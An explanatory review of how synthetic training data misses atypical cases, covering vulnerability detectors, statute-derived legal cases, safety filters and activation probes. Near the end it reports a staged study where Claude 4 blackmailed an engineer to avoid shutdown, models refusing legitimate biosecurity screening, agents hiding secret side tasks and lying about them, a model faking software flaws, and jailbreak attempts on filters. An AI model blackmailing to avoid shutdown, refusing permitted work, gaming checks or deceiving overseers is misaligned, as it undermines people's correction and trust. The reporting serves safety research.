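The generated programs cover all 25 types of flaw in the test, including several that were rare or missing in the other collections. Each program entered the dataset only if two independent checks agreed, one by a formal verification tool, which searches systematically for ways a program can go wrong, and one by a language model. More than a third of the programs did not pass. As with filters on patient cases, this step may have removed some of the subtler examples.

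The first two scores are suspiciously low. Calling every program flawed would score 60%, and reversing every answer of the Juliet-trained detector would score 82%. A detector tested on unfamiliar code should do about as well as guessing, but this one was wrong about four times out of five, so there may be an error in the labels or the scoring. The test programs are also short and self-contained, like the generated ones, so the gain may not carry over to large real programs.

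All these detectors are small by current standards. The one built by Lassoued and colleagues has 693 million parameters. It scored 1,068 on CASTLE's points scale, while the general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1 scored 956. Larger and newer models trained on a lot of real code may depend much less on catalogue examples.

### Real flaws in real programs

*GraftyVul* (Ram, Horner and colleagues, 2026) puts flaws into working software instead of inventing a program around each flaw. The system takes a flaw that a security company found in a client's code and recreates it in one of five host programs, each written in a different language. The result is therefore record-derived. The new feature containing the flaw still has to work alongside the rest of the host program.

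The system also checks that the flaw is real by hiding a secret value in the host program. A test must be able to read or change the secret when the flaw is present but not when it is absent. The program's ordinary tests must still pass. Of 1,361 completed attempts, 301 met these conditions.

People inspected the 301 examples that had passed the automatic checks and rejected 89 of them, nearly 30%, as contrived. In those cases, the language model had found the secret and written it directly into the new feature, so the test could retrieve it without any genuine flaw. In a separate trial, the researchers told the model to pass off obvious, contrived flaws as genuine, and a third of its attempts succeeded.

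The remaining 212 examples cover 23 of the 35 types of flaw that the researchers attempted. The other 12 types produced no examples, so this method loses unusual cases too. The secret-value check probably also favours some flaws over others, because a flaw that only crashes a program, for example, neither reveals nor changes a secret.

The examples keep some of the character of the originals. Three people tried to match 42 of them to ten possible source flaws and were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Nobody has trained a detector on the collection, so it is unknown whether grafted flaws are better training data than Juliet's. Ram and colleagues used the grafted flaws to test a commercial tool that repairs flaws automatically. Some of its repairs broke legitimate features, and others fixed the reported weakness but left the underlying problem in place. The first kind of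 mistake would be hard to detect with Juliet's small programs, because they have few other features to break.

### Opponents look for what the detector misses

Attackers can change what they send in response to a detector, but a disease does not change its symptoms in response to a diagnostic model. If 1% of patients have an unusual form of a disease this year, about 1% will probably have it next year, and a model that misses them will be wrong about roughly the same share of patients.

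Suppose that 99% of phishing emails take a familiar form, which a filter catches 99% of the time. The other 1% take an unusual form, which it catches only 10% of the time. The filter stops 98% of all phishing emails, but nearly half of those it misses have the unusual form, because it catches almost all the familiar ones.

If attackers copy the emails that got through, in the same proportions, the unusual form makes up 48% of the next round and 99% of the one after. By then the filter catches only 11% of phishing, although the filter itself hasn't changed. Its weakness on the unusual form, which barely affected its results on the original data, now accounts for most of the phishing it misses.

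Attackers can't always adapt this quickly. They need to know which attempts succeeded, and the unusual form must still work and not cost too much to produce. Many will not bother if they can find victims who have no filter. Defenders can also retrain the filter once they have examples of the new form. None of the experiments above included an opponent who adapted to the detector, so they don't show how fast attackers adapt in practice.

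A detector affects which flaws are left for attackers to find, even though most software flaws are accidents that nobody shaped to get past it. Suppose 80 of a program's 100 flaws resemble catalogue examples, and a detector finds 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. After developers fix everything it flags, eight catalogue-like flaws and 16 unusual ones remain, so unusual flaws have gone from a fifth of the total to two thirds. The program is much safer, but an attacker now has more reason to study the kind of flaw that the detector handles worst.

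The catalogue and Juliet are also public, so an attacker can guess what a detector trained on them has learned, or train a similar one and look for flaws it misses. Secret training data would make this harder, though an attacker who can query the detector could still learn from its outputs.

More varied training data helps, but an attacker needs only one form of attack that still gets through. Average accuracy on past attacks can therefore be misleading for code detectors, phishing filters, and filters trained on examples written from a policy. A more useful test would report results separately for each known form of attack and let skilled people search for new forms that the detector misses.

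## What happens when legal training cases are written from statutes and treatises?

There is less evidence on law than on medicine or software security. No study seems to have trained one model on cases written from a statute and a similar model on decided cases, then tested both on real disputes. The closest experiments suggest that statute-derived cases can help if developers ask for enough variety, but that simply asking for questions and answers can produce data that makes a model worse.

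### The core and the edge of a rule

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but its application to bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes is less clear. Hart called the clear cases the core of settled meaning and the debatable ones the penumbra. Debatable cases share some features with the standard case but lack others or have additional ones. This closely resembles Shikino and colleagues' definition of atypical presentation in patients.

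Law differs from medicine in what makes a label correct. A man with appendicitis and no pain has appendicitis whether or not a doctor recognises it. According to Hart, no such fact settles whether roller skates are vehicles, and whoever applies the rule "must make a decision which is not dictated to him". If Hart is right, a generator can't work out the correct label for a debatable case from the wording of the rule alone.

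*Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts an objection by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who imagined a working military truck displayed in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule against vehicles excluded it without asking what the rule was for. On this view, a case can fit the words of a statute perfectly and still be unusual, and a generator that has only those words would label it a clear violation.

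### Theft, as a generator would write it

Theft in England and Wales has five elements. The defendant must take or otherwise appropriate something, it must be property and belong to someone else, and the defendant must act dishonestly and intend to deprive the owner of it permanently.

A language model given this definition and asked for training cases would probably write some in which every element is clearly present, such as one where Dan takes Alice's bicycle from outside a shop and sells it. It would also write some in which exactly one element is clearly absent, such as one where Dan takes the bicycle because he mistakes it for his own, or one where he borrows it for an hour and puts it back.

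With five elements, this gives six patterns, one with every element present and five with one missing. If each element can be either present or absent, there are 32 possible patterns (2⁵). If an element can also be disputed, there are 243 (3⁵), of which 211 include at least one disputed element. Many of these would never come to court, but the six easy patterns are a poor sample of those that do.

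A missing element is not like a missing symptom, because a defendant whose case lacks one element has not committed theft. An atypical theft therefore has all five elements, at least arguably, but has one of them in an unusual form. The six patterns leave out such cases, along with several other kinds that lawyers see all the time:

- An element is open to dispute. Dan takes Alice's football season ticket and returns it with two matches left. English law can treat borrowing as an intention to deprive the owner permanently if it amounts to an outright taking, and lawyers could argue about whether this does.
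- The facts raise several offences. If Dan climbs through a window to get the bicycle, he may also have committed burglary. If he knocks Alice down to get it, he may have committed robbery.
- An exception has its own exception. Taking plants that grow on someone else's land can be theft. Picking wild mushrooms there is not, unless the picker does it for sale or another commercial purpose. Dan picks some for dinner and sells what he can't eat.
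- Some facts matter to no element. Alice had insured the bicycle, and she and Dan had quarrelled the week before. A writer who starts from the elements has little reason to mention either, so a model trained on the result may learn that every fact it receives is relevant.

A treatise is probably a better source than the statute for everything except the irrelevant facts. Legal treatises discuss decided cases, many of which became well known because they were difficult, so they may cover borderline cases better than medical textbooks cover unusual patients. *LegalOne* (2026) presents a family of legal models whose training data include reasoning that another model generated from textbooks, authoritative commentaries and academic papers. The developers guided that model to break complex doctrine into accessible steps. This makes the reasoning easier to learn, but it could also reduce a disagreement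 between courts to a single rule.

### Disputed cases and the answer key

Developers often leave out disputed cases because they want questions with definite answers. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generates cases about US bankruptcy law, which lets debtors keep certain property, such as a car up to a set value. Legal experts encoded the statutes so that a program can apply them. The program assembles a debtor's history and belongings, describes them using templates that a lawyer has checked, and calculates the correct answer.

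To make the answers reliable, Servantez and colleagues excluded provisions with subjective standards, such as whether the debtor's property is "reasonably necessary". They also removed references to outside laws and any rule their encoding could not capture. These choices are sensible for a test, and the paper states that it does not aim to represent bankruptcy law perfectly. But a developer who used the same generator for training would be teaching a model about bankruptcy law without the parts that lawyers argue about most.

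Formal checking could still have some use in disputed cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes using formally verified law to train legal AI, discusses Hart's distinction and argues that a program could verify whether an argument addresses every required factor, in the right order and with valid steps between them. This check would reward a model for complete reasoning without deciding who should win.

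The alternative is to let a language model supply the answer, and some judges have already tried something similar. Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that this assumes a single correct answer exists and the model can supply it. Most critics have questioned only whether the model is reliable. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models' judgments about disputed words correlate somewhat with people's, but that the models sometimes give implausible answers when forced to answer yes or no. A generator that labels its own disputed cases this way would give the downstream model a confident answer where people disagree.

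Adding detail to the generated facts may not solve the problem. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) used the court record at each stage of real lawsuits to forecast their outcomes. Richer information sharpened the forecasts for clear cases but did little for hard ones. Some of the uncertainty in the hard cases may come from the judges or the parties rather than the law, but the facts on file did not determine the result whatever its source.

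### Training on cases written from statutes

Legal training data written only from statutes seem to be less common than data drawn from a mixture of sources. The survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that general models such as GPT-4 wrote most of the data used to fine-tune legal models. The main sources were existing datasets, legal advice websites, case documents, exams and question-and-answer sites. Several developers added statutes to reduce errors. In *LawGPT*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain that open models are trained on generated data because proprietary models carry privacy risks and are expensive to run, while open ones perform worse on legal reasoning.

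*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, by Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), is the closest test of statute-derived data. They fine-tuned two open models, LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), on questions and answers generated from German statutes, including the civil and criminal codes, and compared two ways of generating the questions.

In the simple method, GPT-4 was prompted to write a few question-and-answer pairs from a passage. For a section under which possession passes to the heir, a typical question was which law governs the inheritance of possession, and the answer was only the section number.

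The graded method used questions at four levels of difficulty. The easiest asked what a section provides. The next were worded as a client might put them, without naming the law. The third level used short scenarios, such as one in which a tenant dies and an acquaintance removes valuables from the locked flat before the heir arrives. The hardest questions required two or more sections to answer. Using a second prompt, a model then reviewed each question-answer pair and discarded any that was repetitive or whose question could not be answered from the statute text. It discarded about a quarter of the 31,777 candidates.

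| Model and training | Questions on real legal documents | Questions on unseen sections of the civil code |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1, no extra training | 43.0% | 39.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1, simple questions | 35.4% | 37.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1, graded questions | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 3, no extra training | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3, simple questions | 41.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3, graded questions | 54.5% | 76.4% |
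| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 77.2% | 74.7% |

*Share of open-ended answers that GPT-4.1 judged correct.*

The graded questions clearly helped, even on real documents, which included court decisions, legal opinions and administrative papers full of irrelevant material. The gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller, between 4 and 8 points. The simple questions made LLaMA worse at answering open questions about real documents, perhaps because they mostly trained it to recall section numbers.

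The gains were larger on the civil code than on real documents, especially for Gemma (40 points versus 16). With the graded questions, Gemma overtook GPT-5 on the code but remained 23 points behind it on the documents. We would expect this if statute-derived training transfers only partly to real legal text, though the two tests also differ in difficulty and in the kind of answer they require.

The experiment provides little evidence about atypical cases, however. In the tests on real documents, models had to find and reason about information in a text, not decide the dispute it described. Bashir and colleagues also did not separate clear questions from disputed ones, or train a model on real cases for comparison. The graded method differed from the simple one in its review step as well as its variety, so either could have caused the improvement. The review also rejected any answer that relied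 on outside law, which would exclude court rulings on how to read an unclear section. Only 441 of the 23,905 remaining pairs, less than 2%, required more than one section.

*ASP2LJ* (2025) comes closer to testing models on real disputes. The researchers picked several Chinese legal provisions at random and had GPT-4o write a case around them, with facts, an accusation and a defence. They then used the cases to train AI "lawyers", whose arguments help an AI "judge" reach a decision.

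Choosing provisions at random produces cases with several legal issues, which a generator working section by section would miss. But like independent sampling of symptoms, it ignores which provisions tend to come up together, such as those on burglary and theft. GPT-4o also discarded cases it classified as too simple or "anomalous", which could remove the unusual ones. In a quality check of 500 generated cases, 99% counted as realistic, but the check didn't measure whether the set as a whole resembles what courts see.

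The researchers tested the system on 420 real Chinese cases from the SimuCourt collection and on 120 real cases of rare types, a set they named RareCases. They built both the lawyers and the judge on a small model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat.

| System | Correct charge, SimuCourt | Correct charge, RareCases | Civil rulings, SimuCourt | Civil rulings, RareCases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 86.2% | 75.9% | 29.3% | 9.0% |
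| Full system | 89.5% | 85.0% | 40.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 88.1% | 83.5% | 47.6% | 18.6% |

*The columns on civil rulings show F1 scores. SimuCourt figures are for first-instance cases, and its civil rulings include administrative ones.*

The full system improved on Qwen for both common and rare cases, but it could also search more than 27 million real judgments, so the gains may not come from the generated cases alone. When the researchers removed only the lawyers' training on generated cases, the share of correct charges on RareCases fell from 85.0% to 82.3%. Even if all 120 cases in RareCases were criminal, that is a difference of about three cases, which could easily be chance. On 120 cases from SimuCourt, two rounds of this training raised the share of correct charges from 83% to 95%. The training may therefore have helped more with ordinary cases than with rare ones, but the samples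 are too small to be sure.

In this study, a "rare" case is one of an uncommon type, not an unusual example of its type. The rare cases also involved nearly twice as many legal provisions on average (6.9 versus 3.7), so some of the difficulty may come from combining several provisions.

Some developers start from court opinions instead. In *Autodata* (2026), an AI system turns a single legal document into a question with a marking scheme, then revises the question for up to 15 rounds, until it is too hard for a weaker model to answer properly. In this kind of record-derived data, a court opinion can supply both unusual facts and a decision about them, so the generator doesn't have to invent either. Selecting for difficulty also tends to have the opposite effect of a filter that keeps only what the statute text can answer.

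### General models on tax law and invented statutes

The weaknesses of general models on legal problems are better documented, but nobody has traced them to statute-derived training data. Much of the evidence comes from SARA, a test of US tax law introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2020). It contains nine sections of the tax code and 376 short cases written by hand. In some cases the model must decide whether a statement follows from the facts and the law, and in others it must calculate how much tax a person owes.

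SARA contains only core cases in Hart's sense. SARA's creators edited the statutes to make them self-contained and unambiguous, according to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025). A program in the logic language Prolog answers every question correctly.

At first, language models did poorly even on these cases. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) found that GPT-3 answered at most 71% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. GPT-3 also recalled the real tax code inaccurately, so the researchers wrote statutes about nonsense words that it could not have seen. One statute defined a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or "parkinse", then defined each of those. The question was whether a given subsection applied to Alexis, who is a "portle".

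GPT-3 answered 78% of the simplest questions correctly without examples, and all of them with two worked examples. Even with two examples, it answered only 81% correctly when the statute had three levels of definitions with three terms at each. In the tests without examples, about 97% of its errors on statutes with nonsense words, and on the same rules written as plain sentences, came from deciding that a provision applied when it did not. In a criminal case, that error would mean finding an offence when an element was missing.

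Models have since improved a great deal. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 95% of SARA's yes-or-no questions correctly. But the model could often pick out the original wording of a SARA case from several close paraphrases, which suggests it had seen the test during training. The researchers therefore changed the numbers in the cases (by up to 30%), in the statutes, or in both.

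| Model | Original | Case changed | Statute changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-5, translating the case into Prolog | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

*Correct answers to yes-or-no questions that involve numbers.*

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that memorisation inflated the original scores and that models reason more reliably when they translate a case into logic and let a program apply the statute. Both conclusions are plausible. However, ten of the 12 models scored between 81% and 86% on both sets with a single change, although their original scores ranged from 80% to 99%. This odd pattern may mean that some answers in the altered sets are wrong. The Prolog version would still be marked correct for matching any wrong answers,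 because the researchers used the same Prolog statutes to produce the answer key.

On questions that asked for an exact amount of tax, GPT-5's score fell only from 80% to between 74% and 77%. Rewording cases without changing the numbers made little difference to most models' scores. The altered cases are still clear ones, so these results show how well models handle unfamiliar figures, but not how well they handle disputes about what the law means.

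### Irrelevant and misleading facts

Real clients mention many things that do not matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) imitated this by placing blocks of scenic description before and after multiple-choice legal questions. The added text had no legal terms, numbers or instructions, so it should have been easy to ignore. It affected some of the models, all from OpenAI, more than others, and the same change sometimes affected them in opposite directions. According to the paper, the facts that people without lawyers add are likely to cause more trouble, because they are related to the dispute but don't affect its outcome.

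Servantez and colleagues tested 13 models on 9,765 generated bankruptcy problems that varied in the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy dropped sharply on problems with longer chains of reasoning and on those with added statements that obscured the relevant facts. The statute-based generator could produce these messy cases because its designers had built it to add such statements.

*J&H* (2025) inserted misleading statements, such as a supposed expert opinion, into descriptions of criminal cases, then tested several ways to make models more resistant to them. Adding the most relevant legal provision to the prompt helped but did not solve the problem. Adding two typical cases, one of the crime in question and one of a similar crime, did not help. The models seemed to focus on the details of those examples instead of learning which elements mattered. Examples in a prompt differ from training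 data, but the result is a reason to doubt that training on more textbook cases would make a model harder to mislead.

### Rare and easily confused charges

In charge prediction, a model reads the facts of a case and names the offence. Some offences seldom come to court, so even a collection of real judgments has few examples of them. Common charges dominate a natural mix of cases, so overall accuracy can hide poor performance on rare ones. *LegalEvolver* (2026) therefore samples evenly across charges. It uses 1,000 Chinese cases with one defendant and 2,000 from a collection of multi-defendant cases, which together cover 201 charges.

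*GLARE* (2025) looked separately at charges with fewer than 100 cases, such as bribing an organisation, and at pairs of charges that are easy to confuse, such as robbery and snatching. Its system looks up legal knowledge as it reasons. On these charges it outperformed a model reasoning from memory by more than 10% and a model that only retrieved similar cases by more than 5%. Retrieval worked less well because there were few relevant precedents to find. The shortage is in the real data, so this isn't evidence against generated data.

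Statute-derived cases could help with this shortage, as generated cases did with rare diseases. They are less likely to help with charges that models confuse. Robbery involves force or threats against a person, while snatching means openly seizing property without either. A generator working from these definitions would probably write robberies with a knife and snatchings in which the thief grabs a phone and runs. A case in which the owner holds on to a bag and falls is harder to classify, and a thousand clear examples of each offence might not include one like it.

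## Why do the missing cases matter for safety?

A system can do most of its harm on a few atypical cases while its overall accuracy looks good. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases, 300 of them atypical, and gets 2% of the typical cases and 40% of the atypical ones wrong. That makes 194 errors on typical cases and 120 on atypical ones, for an overall error rate of 3.1%. Atypical cases account for 38% of the errors, and for 86% of the harm if each atypical error does ten times as much harm as a typical one.

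The factor of ten is only an illustration. Some atypical errors are especially harmful, such as the reassuring reports about seriously ill patients that became more common in the experiment by He and colleagues. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that AI safety should treat lost variety as a central concern, partly because rare events often dominate outcomes. The examples include unusual road situations for self-driving cars and uncommon patterns that expose security flaws. The claim about rare events is plausible but won't hold everywhere, since an atypical illness can also be mild. Even if all errors did equal harm, atypical cases' share of the harm would be nearly 13 times their share of all cases.

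### Tests with the same gap as the training data

Suppose the developer tests this model on cases generated from the same reference as its training data, and only 0.1% of them are atypical. The measured error rate would be 2.0%. A thousand test cases would include about one atypical case, so even a developer who looked at atypical cases separately would learn almost nothing about the 40% error rate on them. Generating a larger test set from the same reference would make the 2.0% estimate more precise but no closer to 3.1%.

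Such a test can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. An alternative model might get 2.2% of typical cases and 10% of atypical cases wrong. It would score slightly worse on the generated test (2.2% errors against 2.0%), so the developer would keep the first model. But on real cases the alternative would make fewer errors (2.4% against 3.1%) and, with the same weighting, do little more than a third of the harm.

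These averages hold only if cases arrive in their natural proportions. If an opponent sends only atypical inputs, the error rate is 40%, and opponents have a reason to look for such inputs.

The agent that assessed simulated depression patients faced such a test, because nearly all of the patients had every symptom. But generated tests can still reveal serious failures. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) had six AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, act as therapists for simulated patients with alcohol problems. A separate model played each patient and tracked inner states such as hopelessness from one session to the next. Over 369 sessions, some of the AI therapists endorsed patients' delusions or failed to respond properly to a risk of suicide.

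One believable simulated patient is enough to reveal a failure, even if the simulated group isn't representative. Estimating how often the failure would occur, or concluding that a system is safe, does require a representative group. Steenstra and colleagues used 15 patient descriptions, chosen to differ from one another. Running more sessions with those 15 would reveal little about a kind of patient that none of them resembles.

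### Spectrum bias, hidden groups and memorised examples

Medical researchers described the testing problem long before language models existed. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, asked why many diagnostic tests looked excellent at first and later proved nearly useless. One reason was that researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of people, such as patients with obvious disease and healthy volunteers. One of their two main examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein often raised in advanced bowel cancer. Doctors need to detect early cancers and distinguish them from other bowel complaints, which is much harder.

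Researchers now call this spectrum bias. It concerns people without the disease as well as people with it, because a test also has to come back negative for people who look ill but don't have the disease. A generated test set can be too narrow in both groups if its sick patients have every listed sign and its healthy ones have none.

A single label can also hide groups on which a model performs very differently. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls this hidden stratification. One model in the study detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 among patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 among those without one. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those whom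 doctors had already diagnosed. Real X-rays did not prevent this problem, but they did allow the researchers to sort the images and find the weaker group, which would be impossible with synthetic data if the generator never produced that group.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) explains why a single rare example can matter in training. Suppose 20% of all cases belong to 2,000 small groups, each making up 0.01% of the total and having its own correct answer. A training set of 10,000 real cases will contain exactly one example of about 37% of these groups, and none of another 37%. When a group has only one example, a model can get that group right only by memorising the example, because nothing else in the data indicates the answer. A model that treated all these single examples as noise would get an extra 7.4% of all cases wrong (37% of 20%).

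When an odd example appears only once, the model can't distinguish a mistake from the only example of a group that will turn up again. Feldman proved that when such groups together make up a large enough share of cases, the most accurate models have to memorise some examples that look like noise. A generator that works from a general description does not supply those examples, and a filter that discards oddities removes any it does produce. However, the proof concerns what a model can learn from one training set, and a language model may have memorised a similar case during pretraining.

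### Filters trained on a written policy

Some safety systems are trained on cases written from a document. The AI company Anthropic trains filters that block requests and answers about chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, which are then translated, reworded and disguised. The filters are language models fine-tuned on these requests and answers.

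Safeguards trained on synthetic cases work well against requests disguised in new ways. In an automated test, a version aimed at chemical weapons stopped over 95% of attempts that used methods missing from its training data, while the unprotected model refused 14%. But all those attempts were disguised versions of the same ten requests, so the test measured performance on unfamiliar wording more than on unfamiliar dangers. People seeking a cash reward spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get past an earlier prototype. None of them got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten of the questions they were set, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

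The later version was far more selective. How often it wrongly blocked requests depended heavily on how close they were to the forbidden subject.

| Requests | Blocked by the filter |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary conversations with Claude | 0.38% |
| 1,000 users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| School and college chemistry questions (MMLU) | 1.5% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26% |

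*The first two rows show refusals that the filter added to those of the model itself.*

The last row's effect is hard to see in the overall figure. If one conversation in a thousand were a graduate-level chemistry question, wrongly blocking 26% of those questions would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the refusal rate, so someone watching the average would miss a problem that a chemist would notice immediately.

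The training examples may explain part of this. The list of harmless topics included high-school chemistry, soap, food preservation and the properties of household chemicals, few of which would lead a generator to write an advanced technical question. The filter may also have been too weak at interpreting difficult chemistry, which is the explanation Sharma and colleagues suggest. They found that larger filters generally made fewer such mistakes.

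Direct evidence shows that harmless examples close to the boundary matter. When the researchers kept a general pool of harmless text but left out the examples written from the list of harmless topics, the filter became much worse at catching attacks at a given rate of false alarms. In early trials, they could also reduce wrongful refusals by adding the kinds of harmless topic that a previous version had blocked. Borderline cases are the most useful for teaching a filter where the line is, but they are also the easiest to label wrongly. The researchers dropped one source of difficult harmless examples because these were so similar to the forbidden ones that they made the training data noisier.

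Later developers put more weight on such cases. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter trained on about 1.26 million generated examples, of which about 35% are harmful, 17% are ordinary harmless requests and 48% are harmless requests written to be close to a forbidden category. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reports a newer system that blocks only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. This is a substantial success for training data written from a policy, but expert testers outside the paid programme found general ways around an intermediate version, and the 0.05% is another average over all traffic.

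Wrongful refusals can hinder safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked language models to screen stand-ins for genetic sequences, half representing toxins and half representing harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 57 of the 100 toxin stand-ins and 37 of the 100 harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 71 and 18. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed all 200. The cause of these refusals is unknown, so they can't be blamed on training data written from a policy. But an accuracy score based only on the stand-ins Sonnet 5 assessed would leave out 47% of the set, including more than half of the toxins.

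### Detectors trained on generated conversations

Another kind of safety system uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers to flag, for example, a lie or a dangerous situation. Probes take very little compute to run, but training them requires labelled conversations, which are scarce for the situations that developers most want to detect. Developers therefore usually have a language model write these conversations.

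In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o to recognise situations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They tested the probes on six other datasets, most of which contained text by real people. The average AUC was above 0.91, a good result for a probe trained only on generated examples. However, when they allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model they compared it with caught 55%.

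The probe relied partly on telltale words. It classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency". Jokes sometimes caused it to miss dangerous requests. The researchers had anticipated the problem because GPT-4o's first examples relied heavily on particular words, and they had removed many of the worst cases from the training data.

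McKenzie and colleagues also removed conversations from both the training data and the test collections if GPT-4o rated their stakes as middling or uncertain. The test used real text but shared this gap with the training data, so the score of 0.91 describes performance on clear cases. They acknowledge that the probes did worse on collections with more ambiguous examples, where human raters also disagreed more.

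*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured more directly what generated conversations leave out. The study trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. Probes trained on examples from the test collections reached an AUC of about 0.98 for all three. In one set-up, the generators received only a definition and an example of what to write. In another, they also received descriptions of the kinds of conversation in the test.

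| What the probe detects | Generator given a definition | Generator also given the kinds of conversation | Generated conversations of an unfamiliar kind | Existing conversations of an unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply that follows the instruction | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

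*AUC. The middle columns give the range over four generators, each with 590 training examples. For the last two columns, a probe trained on one kind of conversation had to judge the other kinds from the same source.*

The last two columns show how a generated test can mislead. A developer who trained a probe on one kind of generated conversation and tested it on other generated kinds would get a respectable 0.80 for following instructions. The same test with conversations from existing collections gives 0.59, not far above guessing. The generated kinds evidently have more in common with each other than the existing ones do.

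Probes trained on generated conversations of the right kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 even as more examples were added, whereas those trained on existing conversations of that kind reached 0.99 to 1.00. The missing kinds mattered much less for recognising high-stakes situations, where a training set that omitted the tested kind still gave 95% of the benefit. For recognising instruction-following, such a set gave about two thirds. The effect of a gap in the training data therefore depends on what the probe has to recognise.

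Lie detectors have a related weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples that separated truth from features that usually accompany it. In one test, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, 13, is given in round brackets, and a false answer, 11, is given in square brackets. A probe that has learned to recognise whether the model followed the instruction, instead of whether the answer is true, will rate 11 as true and 13 as false. The other two tests separated truth from likely wording and from the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests.

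In many of the older training sets, the lies came with an instruction to lie and the truths with an instruction to be honest. Like textbook patients, such examples have several features that always occur together, so a model can learn any of them and still score perfectly. Unusual combinations would have shown which feature mattered. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. Rewording the usual examples might not have helped, because the problem was the missing combinations.

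Some lies remain hard to detect without training examples of the same kind. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers by four models. On the part built from questions about hazardous subjects, a probe trained on that collection detected the lies, but two probes trained on more general examples did not.

The strongest success comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 163,016 labelled conversations from 28 sources, most of them made by adding a follow-up question to an existing dataset. For example, after a model answers truthfully or falsely, it is asked whether its answer was accurate, and its reply may also be true or false. All four combinations appear in the data, so "yes" is sometimes honest and sometimes a lie, and the probe cannot rely on that word alone to tell which.

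The resulting probes also worked on long tasks in which an AI agent had secret instructions to do something its user had not asked for. Their AUC on two collections of such tasks was 98.7% and 98.0%, slightly higher than the 97.7% and 97.6% achieved by the strongest language models that read only what the agent had done. The probes improved with more training data. They could also distinguish a model that lied when it denied having a hidden goal from one that gave the same denial truthfully.

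Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their dataset as largely artificial, so artificial data can be broad enough to be useful. But the tests were staged too. The agents misbehaved because someone had told them to, and on the longer tasks the researchers had to ask the agent specifically about a "hidden side task" to keep false alarms down. Misconduct that begins without such an instruction might look different.

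### Does conduct learned from a constitution carry over?

Developers also use written principles to train the assistant itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the most detailed report on whether this training carries over to new situations. It concerns staged dilemmas in which an earlier model, Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that this happened largely because nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools.

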